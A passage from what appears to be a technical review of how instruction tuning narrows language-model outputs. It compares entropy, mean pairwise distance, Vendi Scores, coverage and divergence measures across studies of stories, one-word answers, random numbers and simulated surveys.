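The lexical measure, by contrast, showed more diversity after tuning. Its average rose from 0.42 for the base model to 0.58 for both final models, although the Think model's score fell on five of the 15 tasks. On story prompts, the final Think model's lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its mean distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and its Vendi Score from 6.9 to 2.6. After tuning, the stories used more varied words but were more alike in kind. The base model's low lexical score may also reflect repetition within single responses, which is common in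 base models.

### Equal distances with unequal effective numbers

Individual tasks show more disagreement than the averages do. The clearest examples come from the base model. The tasks include questions on contested values (PRISM), requests for short programs (HumanEval), difficult requests from real users (WildBench), and everyday instructions (Alpaca).

| Task | Base model's mean distance | Base model's Vendi Score |
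|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.408 | 4.6 |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 2.5 |
| WildBench | 0.335 | 3.5 |
| Alpaca | 0.319 | 2.2 |

PRISM and HumanEval have almost the same mean distance, but the Vendi Score for PRISM is nearly twice as high. Sixteen responses that all lay 0.41 apart would have a Vendi Score of about 5.5, and the PRISM result is close to this case. If twelve responses were identical and the other four were copies of one unrelated response, the mean distance would be 0.40 but the Vendi Score only 1.75. The HumanEval result is nearer to this second case. The base model's attempts at a program therefore seem to fall into a few groups that lie far apart, the pattern that makes mean distance misleading, though here it appears before tuning. The base model's first attempt at a HumanEval problem passed only 1.6% of the time, so some of the groups may be different kinds of failure.

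On Alpaca, mean distance fell by 54% between the base model and the final Think model, from 0.319 to 0.146, but the Vendi Score fell by only 9%, from 2.2 to 2.0. The tuned model's responses lay much closer together but varied in nearly as many directions. A third measure, which uses a classifier to score how far the responses contradict rather than entail one another, rose from 0.68 to 0.85. These results fit a base model that often repeated itself on this task and occasionally wrote something very different.

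On Alpaca, mean distance showed a much larger loss than the effective number did, although in theory mean distance may understate a collapse. If the base model gave a few widely separated kinds of response, much of the lost distance came from the gaps between those kinds, where there were no responses. Grouping the responses by meaning and counting the groups would show whether the base model did this.

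### Lost errors and lost correct answers

A fall in either measure may be an improvement if the outputs that disappeared were wrong. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated the mean distance over all 16 responses and again over just the correct ones. If tuning lowers the first figure and leaves the second unchanged, the model has lost only its errors. If both fall by the same amount, its correct answers have become more alike.

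The share of the loss that remained among correct answers ranged from under 10% on HumanEval to 83% on IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions about format. It was 38% on the programming set MBPP and between 57% and 64% on mathematics.

These shares are less precise than they look. The calculation requires at least two correct responses to a problem, so it covers more problems for a tuned model than for a base model that fails most of them. On HumanEval, the base model found a correct program within 16 attempts for only 14% of the 164 problems, so its figure is based on at most 23 problems. The share also depends on how it is calculated. On MBPP, the final Think model's average distance is 0.202 below the base model's over all responses and 0.132 below it among correct ones. Dividing the second difference by the first would give a share of 65%.

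On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Vendi Score among correct responses was 1.7 for the base model and 1.3 for the final Think model. The true gap is probably wider, because the score tends to be too low when it is calculated from fewer responses, and the base model had about 8.5 correct responses per problem while the Think model had about 15.

The narrowing affects how much repeated sampling helps. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points, to 93.4%. The Think model also had little room to improve, because every model in the study solved between 94% and 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts.

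In another experiment, both measures rose as quality fell. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, the final Think model's mean distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 and its Vendi Score rose from 2.2 to 3.0. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, its mean distance rose from 0.091 to 0.220, but the share of its summaries that a judging model preferred to the reference summaries fell from 98% to 50%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that removing the reasoning recovers no diversity on any task. The summary results suggest otherwise, but the distance hardly changed on most other tasks, so their main conclusion holds outside summarisation.

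### Entropy of stories and one-word answers

Studies that count labelled answers instead of measuring distances find the same collapse. Springer and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of eight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on stories that begin "Once upon a time". The average entropy of the story labels rose with model size among base models and fell among tuned models, so the gap was widest for the largest models. Asking for several stories in one conversation, or for a list of ideas first, raised the entropy of the tuned models but did not close the gap.

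Those tuned models are official releases, whose training generally combines SFT with preference tuning, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Springer and colleagues also ran experiments with SFT alone. Models that fitted the SFT data better had lower entropy, and adding SFT examples lowered it further. Collapse therefore does not require preference tuning. Larger models fit the data more closely, which may explain why they lose more entropy.

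They also tested a remedy that separates ideas from wording. During pretraining, the model learns to write a short description of a document's topic and content before the document itself. During SFT, it learns to write a response that suits a given description, but the training does not change how it chooses descriptions. At 2.5 billion parameters, this closed roughly 85% of the gap with the base model on the story task. The remedy protects the distribution over ideas, so its success supports the view that ordinary SFT narrows it.

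One-word answers are even easier to count. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and compared the answers by exact match. The models range from GPT-3.5 to releases from autumn 2026. For trees, 95% of all answers were "oak". When the request was simply to pick a word, 46% were "serendipity". In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer accounted for at least 80% of the answers.

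These shares pool all the models, so they reflect both how much models resemble each other and how much each one repeats itself. A model can repeat itself without resembling the others. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs, while most models say cheddar. Its entropy in that sample is zero, and so is its mean pairwise distance in any embedding. DeepSeek's v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, and the choice between entropy and distance makes no difference in those categories either.

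Parikh sampled published checkpoints 20 times per request to find out when the narrowing happens. The table shows the average entropy of each checkpoint's own answers, in bits. "RL" is the final stage of reinforcement learning.

| Model family | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

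SFT accounts for 88% of the total fall in entropy in the largest model and 73% in the second. In Tülu 3, DPO lowered entropy by a further 0.05 bits and reinforcement learning then raised it by 0.12 bits. Entropy measured from twenty samples cannot exceed 4.32 bits, so the base models' true entropies are probably higher than the measured values.

Part of the drop at SFT comes from learning to answer the question, since a base model may continue the text with something else. Parikh checked this by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to about six popular answers per category. The base models already ranked the panel's favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. In the 32-billion-parameter model, SFT left that share at 68% but raised the favourite's average probability among the candidates from 0.44 to 0.58.

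Parikh compared the panel's answers with published surveys that asked people to list examples of a category, counting only each person's first example. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories. With one vote per model, the effective number of answers over 14 categories was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the people. The people were American undergraduates from around 2004, and a broader group would probably have varied more. One exception was the country category, where two thirds of the participants named the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others. This is the over-dispersion that Skobelev and colleagues describe.

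### Embeddings that mislead for other reasons

In Parikh's pilot study, embedding distance and exact counts disagreed. A measure of embedding dispersion on free-form answers ranked Baidu's ernie-4.5 as the model whose content differed most from the rest. The distance turned out to come from the model's long answers and formatting, so it gave little information about which answers the model chose. When it had to answer in one word, ernie-4.5 was in the more conventional half of the panel and never gave an answer that no other model gave.

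Embeddings can also make answers look too similar. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used embedding similarity to study responses to about 26,000 open-ended queries. As Parikh recounts, it found that models repeat themselves and, even more strongly, resemble one another. Schaeffer and colleagues later re-examined the evidence and found that 20% to 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers passed the study's threshold for similarity, which means the measure overstates collapse. Some of the effect survived their stricter test.

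A comparison of essays by people and by language models shows how much diversity scores depend on what the embedding represents. Su and colleagues scored about 800 essays from each group, on the same topics, with their emb-diversity tool, using one embedding for meaning and another for style.

| Embedding and measure | Human essays | Model essays |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning, Vendi Score | 89.0 | 83.8 |
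| Meaning, mean pairwise distance | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Style, Vendi Score | 3.3 | 1.57 |
| Style, mean pairwise distance | 0.348 | 0.089 |

For meaning, the Vendi Score is 6% lower for the models and the mean distance only 0.1% lower. The models vary far less in style, with a Vendi Score 52% lower and a mean distance 74% lower. The choice of embedding therefore affected the result more than the choice of measure did.

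The essays are weak evidence about mode collapse because they compare models with people rather than with base models. Each collection also covers many topics, so most pairs of essays differ in topic. This keeps the mean distance high even if essays on the same topic are very similar.

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) measured diversity without embeddings by counting grammatical constructions and word types in news paragraphs written by people and by language models. It used Shannon entropy and the Simpson index, which equals $1 - C$ and is therefore the variance of one-hot vectors. Diversity was lower in newer tuned models than in older base models, especially for word types. The models also differ in age, size and maker, so the study does not establish that tuning caused the lower diversity.

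### Random numbers

The distances between numbers are fixed, so the frequencies of numerical answers are enough to calculate both variance and entropy. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each. The base models came fairly close to uniform, while the tuned versions strongly favoured 7. West and Potts measured the departure from uniformity with Pearson's $\chi^2$, which rises with the collision probability and so belongs with the entropy-type measures. It was roughly ten or more times higher for the tuned models than for their base models. Among the tuned versions, the one with SFT alone departed less from uniformity than those that also had preference tuning.

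The variance of those answers is harder to infer. Meta's own tuned version gave 7 most of the time, but variance can be high even when one number has a large share of the answers. If a model answered 7 half the time and 0 the other half, the variance would be 12.25, compared with 10 for a uniform choice.

West and Potts also asked for ten numbers in a single response. The tuned models' overall frequencies became more even because the models avoided repeats. A random sequence of that length most often contains three repeated numbers, while the tuned models' sequences most often contained none. Pooling frequencies from such sequences would therefore hide a model's collapse.

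A later paper, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026), gives enough detail to set limits on the variance. It calculates the probability of every integer in a range directly, multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that spell the number by the probability that the model then stops. This avoids sampling error. For integers from 1 to 30, the tuned model had lower Shannon entropy than the base model in all 15 pairs. The smallest fall was from 4.82 to 4.61 bits, and several tuned models gave one number almost every time.

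The paper reports no variances, but its figures put bounds on them. A uniform choice from 1 to 30 has a variance of 74.9, and a base model's published distance from uniform limits how far its variance can fall below that. A tuned model's variance is largest if every answer other than its favourite is at the end of the range farthest from the favourite. Applying this reasoning to four of the most collapsed models gives the following limits.

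| Model | Entropy, base (bits) | Entropy, tuned (bits) | Variance, base | Variance, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.83 | under 0.01 | at least 48 | at most 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4.77 | 0.03 | at least 41 | at most 0.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.71 | 0.15 | at least 39 | at most 5.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.07 | 0.07 | at least 12 | at most 1.7 |

Variance and entropy must both have fallen in these four pairs. The prompts differed, since the base models saw two worked examples and the tuned models had "Answer:" already written for them, but that is unlikely to explain differences of this size. The released models mix SFT with preference tuning, so the figures do not show which stage was responsible.

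Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for a uniform random integer from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls. The variance of its answers is at most 740, which would be the average squared distance from 42 if all the other answers had been 100. A uniform choice has a variance of 833. The entropy of its answers is at most 2.2 bits, compared with 6.64 for a uniform choice.

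Asking for random numbers is a poor test for scattered modes, because models tend to favour the middle of the range. In Ansari's 15 tuned models, the favourite number between 1 and 30 was never below 14 or above 25, and tuned models almost never gave 1 or 30. Two equally likely numbers would have to be at least 18 apart to exceed the variance of a uniform choice, but numbers from 14 to 25 are at most 11 apart. A model that settled on two of these favourites would therefore have lower variance, as well as lower entropy, than a uniform choice.

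### Opposite ends of a scale

Jang and colleagues came closest to testing the scattered case. They told GPT-4o to choose among five options so that the first and last each came up half the time and the three in between never did. If the options are numbered 1 to 5, the requested distribution has a variance of 4 and an entropy of 1 bit. The model gave the first option in all 200 separate calls, so both measures were zero.

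GPT-4o's separate answers collapsed to one end even though the model understood the request and could describe the target distribution. Jang and colleagues measured error with the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. Across five tasks, the average error was 0.52 when GPT-4o answered one call at a time, but 0.03 when it wrote out the whole distribution in a single response.

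They also compared base and tuned versions of three open models on a similar target over five options, with 40% on the first and fifth, 10% on the second and fourth, and nothing on the third.

| Model | Error, base | Error, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A model that always chose the same end would have an error of 0.60, so the Qwen result is consistent with complete collapse. The tuned Llama model's error of 0.35 means that it used both ends, since a model that never used one of them would have an error of at least 0.40. The error would be exactly 0.35 if the model chose one end 75% of the time and the other 25%. The entropy would then be 0.81 bits, less than half of the target's 1.72, while the variance would be 3.0, not far below the target's 3.4. That would be a clear case of scattered modes. But many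 other distributions have the same error, including some that use all five options, so the error alone does not establish that this is what happened.

In OLMo 2, the average error over five targets rose at each tuning stage, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. SFT and DPO contributed about equally to this rise, whereas SFT had most of the effect in Parikh's one-word answers. The two studies used different model versions and measures, so they don't establish how much each stage contributes in general. Public descriptions of the tuned Mistral model mention SFT but no RLHF, and its average error still rose from 0.20 to 0.45.

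Jang and colleagues then tested opinions by giving GPT-4o descriptions of imaginary respondents and asking it to answer survey questions on a five-point scale. They repeated the call 50 times for each of 100 combinations of respondent and question. In 57 of them the answer never changed, so variance and entropy were both zero. The average entropy was 9% of the maximum, or about 0.2 bits. This consistency is not a fault in itself, because a real person might also repeat an answer. But when Jang and colleagues pooled the answers of 100 imaginary people per question, the average error against real survey results was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when they asked the model to describe the population's answers directly.

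None of these studies shows a tuned model that keeps only a few answers, far enough apart that the mean distance stays high. Equal rewards for distant answers could in theory produce such a model, but in most of the collapses with published frequencies, the model converged on a single answer, which lowers both kinds of measure. Scattered modes seem most plausible in open-ended writing, where the evidence is thin. Springer and colleagues report labels for stories but no distances, while Karouzos and colleagues report distances between stories but don't count the different plots.

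## Judging whether low diversity is a fault

Tuning lowered both entropy and mean distance in most of the comparisons so far, but neither measure shows how varied a model's output should be. An entropy of 1 bit is low when the prompt asks for a story setting, but too high when it asks for the capital of France. A researcher can call a low value a fault only by comparing it with a reference, and the conclusion about the same model can change with the reference chosen.

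### Choosing the reference

The base model is the most convenient reference because it is easy to sample and differs from the tuned model only in the tuning, so comparing the two isolates the effect of tuning. But some of the base model's variety consists of errors, which tuning should remove. Pretraining also doesn't aim to reproduce any particular population's mix of answers, so a tuned model that departs from its base model may better match the people it should represent.

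Human responses are the natural reference for a model that stands in for people, such as a simulated survey respondent, but the researcher has to choose which people to compare it with. The American students in Parikh's comparison mostly named their own country, and students elsewhere would presumably have named a different one.

Web sources are a suitable comparison for a model that people consult for information, because they might otherwise have searched the web. Web pages contain errors too, so a wider range of claims is not always better.

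The set of valid answers excludes errors by definition. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) use this set to ask how much of the available knowledge a model passes on. If a question has one right answer, the set has one member and the ideal entropy is zero. For other questions, someone has to compile the set, and doing so doesn't determine how often each answer should come up.

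The same task can call for consistency in one respect and variety in another. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) gives the example of a mathematics problem, where the final answer should stay the same but different explanations or methods may help. A researcher could therefore want entropy near zero over final answers and well above zero over methods. Language-model judges given the kind of diversity that mattered for each task produced scores that correlated at 0.93 with human annotations, compared with 0.81 for embedding measures and 0.67 for vocabulary measures.

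### Why a fitted model can miss the target on either side

Skobelev and colleagues studied the case where the reference is also the source of the training data. They asked whether SFT inherently pushes the collision ratio $R$, the model's collision probability divided by the target's, consistently above or consistently below 1.

Let $p$ be the target's list of probabilities and $q$ the fitted model's. Each training run sees different data and gives a slightly different $q$. Write $b$ for the bias, the average $q$ over many runs minus $p$. The average ratio is then

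$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{\operatorname{Tr}\operatorname{Cov}(q) + \lVert b \rVert^2 + 2\,p \cdot b}{C(p)}$$

The first term in the numerator is the variance of each answer's probability between training runs, summed over all answers, which is different from the variance of the outputs. Neither this term nor the squared bias can be negative, so both push towards mode collapse. The last term, the *alignment*, is positive if the errors add probability to answers that are already common in the target and negative if they take probability away from them.

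The four story settings, with target probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, show each term at work.

| Fitted model | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Average $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always repeats one randomly chosen training response | 0.656 | 0 | 0 | 2.91 |
| chooses evenly among the four settings | 0 | 0.094 | −0.188 | 0.73 |
| always answers "a lighthouse" | 0 | 0.344 | 0.313 | 2.91 |

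The first model has no bias, since it produces each setting at the target rate over many runs, but every run has collapsed completely. The second has learned nothing from the data and is over-dispersed.

Measuring the terms required a target with known probabilities and many repeated runs, so Skobelev and colleagues invented two artificial languages in which each token's probability depends on the previous 16. They trained 100 small models at each of 100 sample sizes on each language. The models trained on the first language started from random weights. They were over-dispersed at the smallest sample sizes and collapsed at most of the larger ones. The models trained on the second language had first learned to favour 32 common tokens. With 500 training sequences, their average ratio was 4.53, mostly because the runs differed so much. Alignment never accounted for more than 31% of the excess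 over 1.

### A limit on the gap

A model that matches the target closely cannot be far off in its diversity. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

where the KL divergence uses natural logarithms. The collision probability is an average over pairs of responses of a score between 0 and 1, so it can differ between target and model by at most the total variation distance between their distributions over pairs. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between the pair distributions. Because the two responses in a pair are independent, this divergence is twice the divergence for single responses, and the factors cancel. The argument works equally well if a kernel with values between 0 and 1 replaces exact matching.

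In the story settings, the target's collision probability is 0.34, and a divergence of 0.04 limits the gap to 0.2. The model's effective number at order 2 must then lie between 1.8 and 7.0, compared with 2.9 for the target.

The bound is of little use for long texts. KL divergence adds up over tokens, so a 200-token response with an average divergence of 0.005 per token reaches a total of 1. At that total, the bound allows a gap of 1, the largest possible. The bound also works in only one direction, because a gap of zero does not mean that the two distributions are alike.

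### Survey answers and computer programs

Skobelev and colleagues tested whether real models approach the target as they train on more of its data. They used four small models and three surveys, which were the US General Social Survey (GSS), the American National Election Studies (ANES), and the World Values Survey (WVS) in 22 countries. They call the starting models "base" models, although all four had already been instruction-tuned. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for one lettered option. The models' probabilities for the letters gave their exact collision probability, and pairs of real respondents from the same group gave the human one. The table shows the median ratio over thousands of combinations of question and group, before any fine-tuning on survey answers.

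| Starting model | GSS | WVS | ANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

Three of the four models had between about a third and two thirds of the human effective number of answers. After fine-tuning on all the available data (1.5 to 4.7 million answers per survey), every median ratio to the human number was between 0.99 and 1.02. About 3,000 answers were enough to bring the medians within 10% of 1.

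Fine-tuning on smaller amounts of data could do harm. Qwen3.5 2B started at 0.99 on the GSS and rose as high as 2.22 early in fine-tuning before it recovered. A developer who tuned it on only a few hundred survey answers might have caused a collapse that more of the same data would have reversed.

The human figures included people whose answers the models had trained on. Against respondents left out of both training and validation, the final medians were slightly higher, from 1.03 to 1.08.

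The third experiment used CodeNet, a collection of people's solutions to programming problems. Complete programs almost never match exactly, so Skobelev and colleagues measured how similar two programs were by counting the edits needed to turn one's syntax tree into the other's. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem. The medians below compare each model on the same problems before and after fine-tuning.

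| Model family | Median ratio before | Median ratio after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, first model | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Gemma, second model | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen, first model | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen, second model | 0.84 | 1.00 |

All four moved closer to 1, though the first Gemma model barely improved. The Qwen results are less reliable. Only programs that parse as valid Python count, and at the start just 43% of one Qwen model's outputs and 14% of the other's parsed. The models also ran with different default settings, one of them in a mode that writes out its reasoning first.

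The CodeNet ratio has the same weakness as mean pairwise distance, because the average similarity of two programs is 1 minus their average distance. A model that wrote only two very different solutions to each problem could have a ratio close to 1. The survey ratios don't have this problem because they count exact matches.

### What more data cannot fix

The claim in the title *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* holds when a model is fine-tuned on answers from the target population. Springer and colleagues and Parikh found that ordinary SFT narrowed models' outputs, which is consistent with that claim because SFT moves a model towards the distribution its demonstrations come from. If other models wrote the demonstrations, as they did for Olmo 3, a model that imitates them perfectly will have the same range of answers as those models.

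Preference tuning has a further problem. Let $\pi^*$ be the best possible policy under the preference objective and $\hat\pi$ the policy that training actually produces. Skobelev and colleagues split the gap into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(\hat\pi)] - C(p) = \big(\mathbb{E}[C(\hat\pi)] - C(\pi^*)\big) + \big(C(\pi^*) - C(p)\big)$$

More data can shrink the first part but not the second, which depends on the objective. In the example of the ten film ratings, where only 1 and 10 earn a reward and $\beta = 0.25$, the optimal policy has a collision probability of 0.435. If the target population chooses evenly among the ratings, its collision probability is 0.1, so even a perfectly trained model has a ratio of 4.35. Skobelev and colleagues present this split as a method of accounting and did not measure either part in a preference-tuned model.

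### Claims in model answers and on the web

No survey supplies a target distribution for a question such as what to know about the Berlin Wall, so Wright and colleagues used web search results instead. They chose 155 topics, 125 of them tied to 12 countries, and collected the top 40 Google results for each topic's name. They also put each topic into 200 prompt templates like "write me an essay about [topic]." They ran each prompt on their 27 models, released between late 2022 and 2025, once from memory and once with passages from search results in the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation). This produced 1.7 million responses.

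They computed the effective number at order 1 from the grouped claims, after rarefying the models' samples to equal coverage. GPT-5 had the highest average of any model, at 2,621 claims per topic, while web search reached 3,110 (18.7% more). The true gap is probably wider, because the search sample often had lower coverage than the models' samples and so captured less of the full variety of search results.

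Several other differences were statistically clear. Models without retrieval had an effective number of about 940, and retrieval added about 657. Compared with medium-sized models, the effective number was about 219 higher for small models and about 186 lower for large ones. Newer versions were more diverse than older ones in most model families, with Qwen as the exception.

These figures don't measure how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same prompt repeatedly. Each model gave one response to each of the 200 templates in each setting, so part of the variety comes from the templates, and a model could score well even if it always gave the same answer to a given template. The comparison also doesn't account for whether the claims are true. If a web page makes a false claim that every model rightly omits, the web's score goes up.

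Wright and colleagues also computed the mean pairwise cosine similarity of the same responses. Web search still appeared more varied, but the differences by model size and retrieval disappeared, along with most of the improvement over time. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the average similarity fell by 0.2, while the effective number of claims rose more than fivefold. This is evidence from real model outputs for counting distinct claims rather than measuring distance. However, the entropy was calculated from single claims and the distance from whole responses, so splitting the texts into claims may explain part of the difference.

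### Equal entropy on different answers

Even with a good reference, comparing entropies can miss a complete mismatch. Suppose that people, when asked for a story setting, choose evenly among a lighthouse, a railway station, a desert and a submarine, while a model chooses evenly among a castle, a forest, a hospital and a spaceship. Both distributions have an entropy of 2 bits and a collision probability of 1/4, so the collision ratio is 1. If all eight settings are unrelated, both also have a mean pairwise distance of 0.75. The model therefore matches people perfectly on every concentration measure used here, whether based on entropy or variance, even though it never gives an answer that a person gave.

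Two additional measures can detect the mismatch. *Coverage* is the share of the reference's answers that the model gives at all. (This is not the sample coverage used in rarefaction.) A *divergence* compares the probabilities answer by answer. Total variation distance, which Jang and colleagues used, is the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions match. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint and ranges from 0 to 1 when measured in bits.

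| The model's answers | Entropy (bits) | Coverage | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the reference's four, equally likely | 2 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| two of the four and two new ones, equally likely | 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| four new ones, equally likely | 2 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| the reference's four, at 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 | 1.36 | 100% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

In the last row, the model still gives every answer, so coverage stays at 100%, but the imbalance appears in entropy and both divergences. Entropy also helps show whether a divergence means the model has become narrower or has just moved elsewhere, which can't be determined from the divergence alone.

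On the surveys, Qwen3.5 2B had median collision ratios of 0.99 to 1.10, which alone would suggest that it needed no correction. But before fine-tuning, every model's median total variation distance from the human answers was at least 0.318 on every survey, so for a typical question at least about a third of Qwen3.5 2B's probability was on the wrong options. It was also too concentrated on some questions and too varied on others, which the median ratio doesn't show. After fine-tuning on all the data, the four models' median distances fell to between 0.057 and 0.109.

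The final distances were larger when measured against unused respondents, from 0.187 to 0.282, but much of that may be sampling noise. Some groups had only five such respondents. If a population splits evenly between two options, a sample of five will differ from that even split by 0.19 on average, so a perfect model would seem to be wrong by that much.

When estimated from samples, the KL divergence of the reference from the model is infinite if the model never gives an answer that the reference does. Skobelev and colleagues replaced tiny probabilities with $10^{-7}$ before computing it, and the result depends on that floor. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence are finite without a floor.

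### Coverage of the valid answers

Kirsten and colleagues measured how many of the valid answers ten models gave. They asked for texts about a well-known member of a profession and checked the names against Wikipedia's lists. For physicists, models named only about 6% of the people on the list, most often Einstein. All ten models together covered between 2% and 24% of the list, depending on the profession. The researchers also asked for a proof that there are infinitely many primes. Mathematicians have published at least 200, but the models shown as examples in the paper gave only Euclid's in ten attempts.

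Low coverage partly reflects the number of samples. A model that picks uniformly at random from a list of 1,000 names covers only 9.5% of it, on average, in 100 attempts. A fair comparison is therefore the coverage that uniform random choice, or a group of people, would reach in the same number of attempts. The number of samples doesn't explain the concentration on Einstein.

A model can sometimes still produce answers that are missing from its usual outputs. Kirsten and colleagues distinguish *accessible* diversity, which ordinary prompting brings out, from *latent* diversity, which they measured by repeatedly asking for a new answer and ruling out the earlier ones. In some cases accessible diversity was only 1% of latent diversity. Ordinary prompting gave between 1.9 and 4 different valid names in ten attempts. Asking for alternatives raised the number for every model but also produced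 errors. The repeated requests added no new valid name in 22% of rounds, and 71% of the names from Qwen 2.5 in such tests were invalid. A coverage score therefore needs to be reported with the share of outputs that are valid, because a model could otherwise raise its coverage by guessing.

Kirsten and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia's lists have their own gaps and biases. They also don't treat every narrow answer as a fault. A standard answer often serves the user well. Narrowness matters more when people want to explore or compare, or when millions of them receive the same example.

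Coverage can also show whose answers a model has kept. Wright and colleagues matched models' claims about eight countries to Wikipedia articles in English and in a local language. For five countries, the claims that matched English Wikipedia were significantly more diverse than those that matched the local-language version, and the local language was not ahead for any country. The models' total effective number of claims could not have shown this difference.

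### When the spread is the target

In survey simulation, a model must sometimes reproduce the variance of people's answers. For example, a survey might ask people to rate how warmly they feel towards a political party on a scale from 0 to 100. If the answers are split evenly among 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52, the entropy is 2.32 bits and the variance is 2. If they are split evenly among 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, the entropy is the same but the variance is 1,250. A simulation could match this entropy and still fail at its main task by confusing a population that agrees with one that is deeply divided.

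Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, tested this with ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, now several generations old. They described 7,530 ANES respondents to the model and had it answer 30 times as each one, on scales of this kind. The average ratings were all close to the human ones, within one standard deviation. But the answers varied too little, especially about racial and religious groups.

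The missing spread matters in practice because researchers use the standard deviation, $\sigma$, to plan how many people to interview. The number needed to detect a difference $\delta$ grows with $(\sigma/\delta)^2$. Bisbee and colleagues asked how many respondents would be needed to detect a change since 2012 in the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party.

| | ANES respondents | ChatGPT |
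|---|---|---|
| Change since 2012 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Standard deviation | 31.4 | 16.1 |
| Respondents needed for an 80% chance of detection | 129 | 16 |

A researcher who trusted the simulation would interview 16 people and probably fail to detect the change. ChatGPT also exaggerated the change, but its smaller standard deviation alone would have cut the required sample from 129 people to about 35.

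In a simulated survey, the variance that matters is that of the whole population, so the researcher, unlike someone testing for collapse, should pool the answers to all the prompts before computing it. A model can give one fixed answer per simulated person and still match the population's variance if the people differ enough from one another.

*Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared data from 15 models with seven social surveys on five kinds of pattern, from single variables to sequences of life events. The models tended to reduce real differences between people to a few simplified types. Early results suggested that training on data from the field makes the simulations more realistic.

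*Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (2025) argues that such shrinkage results from limited model capacity and from objectives that reward accurate prediction. In survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, enough human data removed the collapse, which suggests that it is not inevitable. But the experiments measured how often answers matched, and a model can get that rate right while its answers lie too close together on the scale.

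### Comparing distributions on an ordered scale

A model can match the variance of people's answers and still be less diverse. Suppose people choose evenly among the ten film ratings, while a model answers 3 and 8 a third of the time each, and 2 and 9 a sixth of the time each. Both distributions have a mean of 5.5 and a variance of 8.25. But the model never uses six of the ten ratings, and its entropy is 1.92 bits, compared with 3.32 for people.

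A divergence that takes account of the scale can catch errors in both spread and shape. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. On a scale from 1 to 10 it is

$$W_1(P, Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{9} |F_P(k) - F_Q(k)|$$

where $F(k)$ is the share of answers at or below $k$. Dividing by 9 gives a score between 0 and 1. For the model with four ratings, $W_1$ is 0.87 steps.

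Total variation distance ignores the order of the options. If half the population answers 1 and half answers 10, a model that splits evenly between 2 and 9 and a model that splits evenly between 5 and 6 both have a total variation distance of 1, but their Wasserstein distances are 1 step and 4 steps. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) points out that total variation is the Wasserstein distance when every two different answers are 1 apart. Collision probability and mean pairwise distance are related in the same way. In both pairs, the measure that uses distances between answers suits an ordered scale, and the other suits unordered options, such as kinds of tree. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reports both total variation and Wasserstein distance for its opinion surveys.

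If the distances are squared, the result separates into three parts:

$$W_2^2 = (\mu_P - \mu_Q)^2 + (\sigma_P - \sigma_Q)^2 + 2\sigma_P\sigma_Q(1 - \rho)$$

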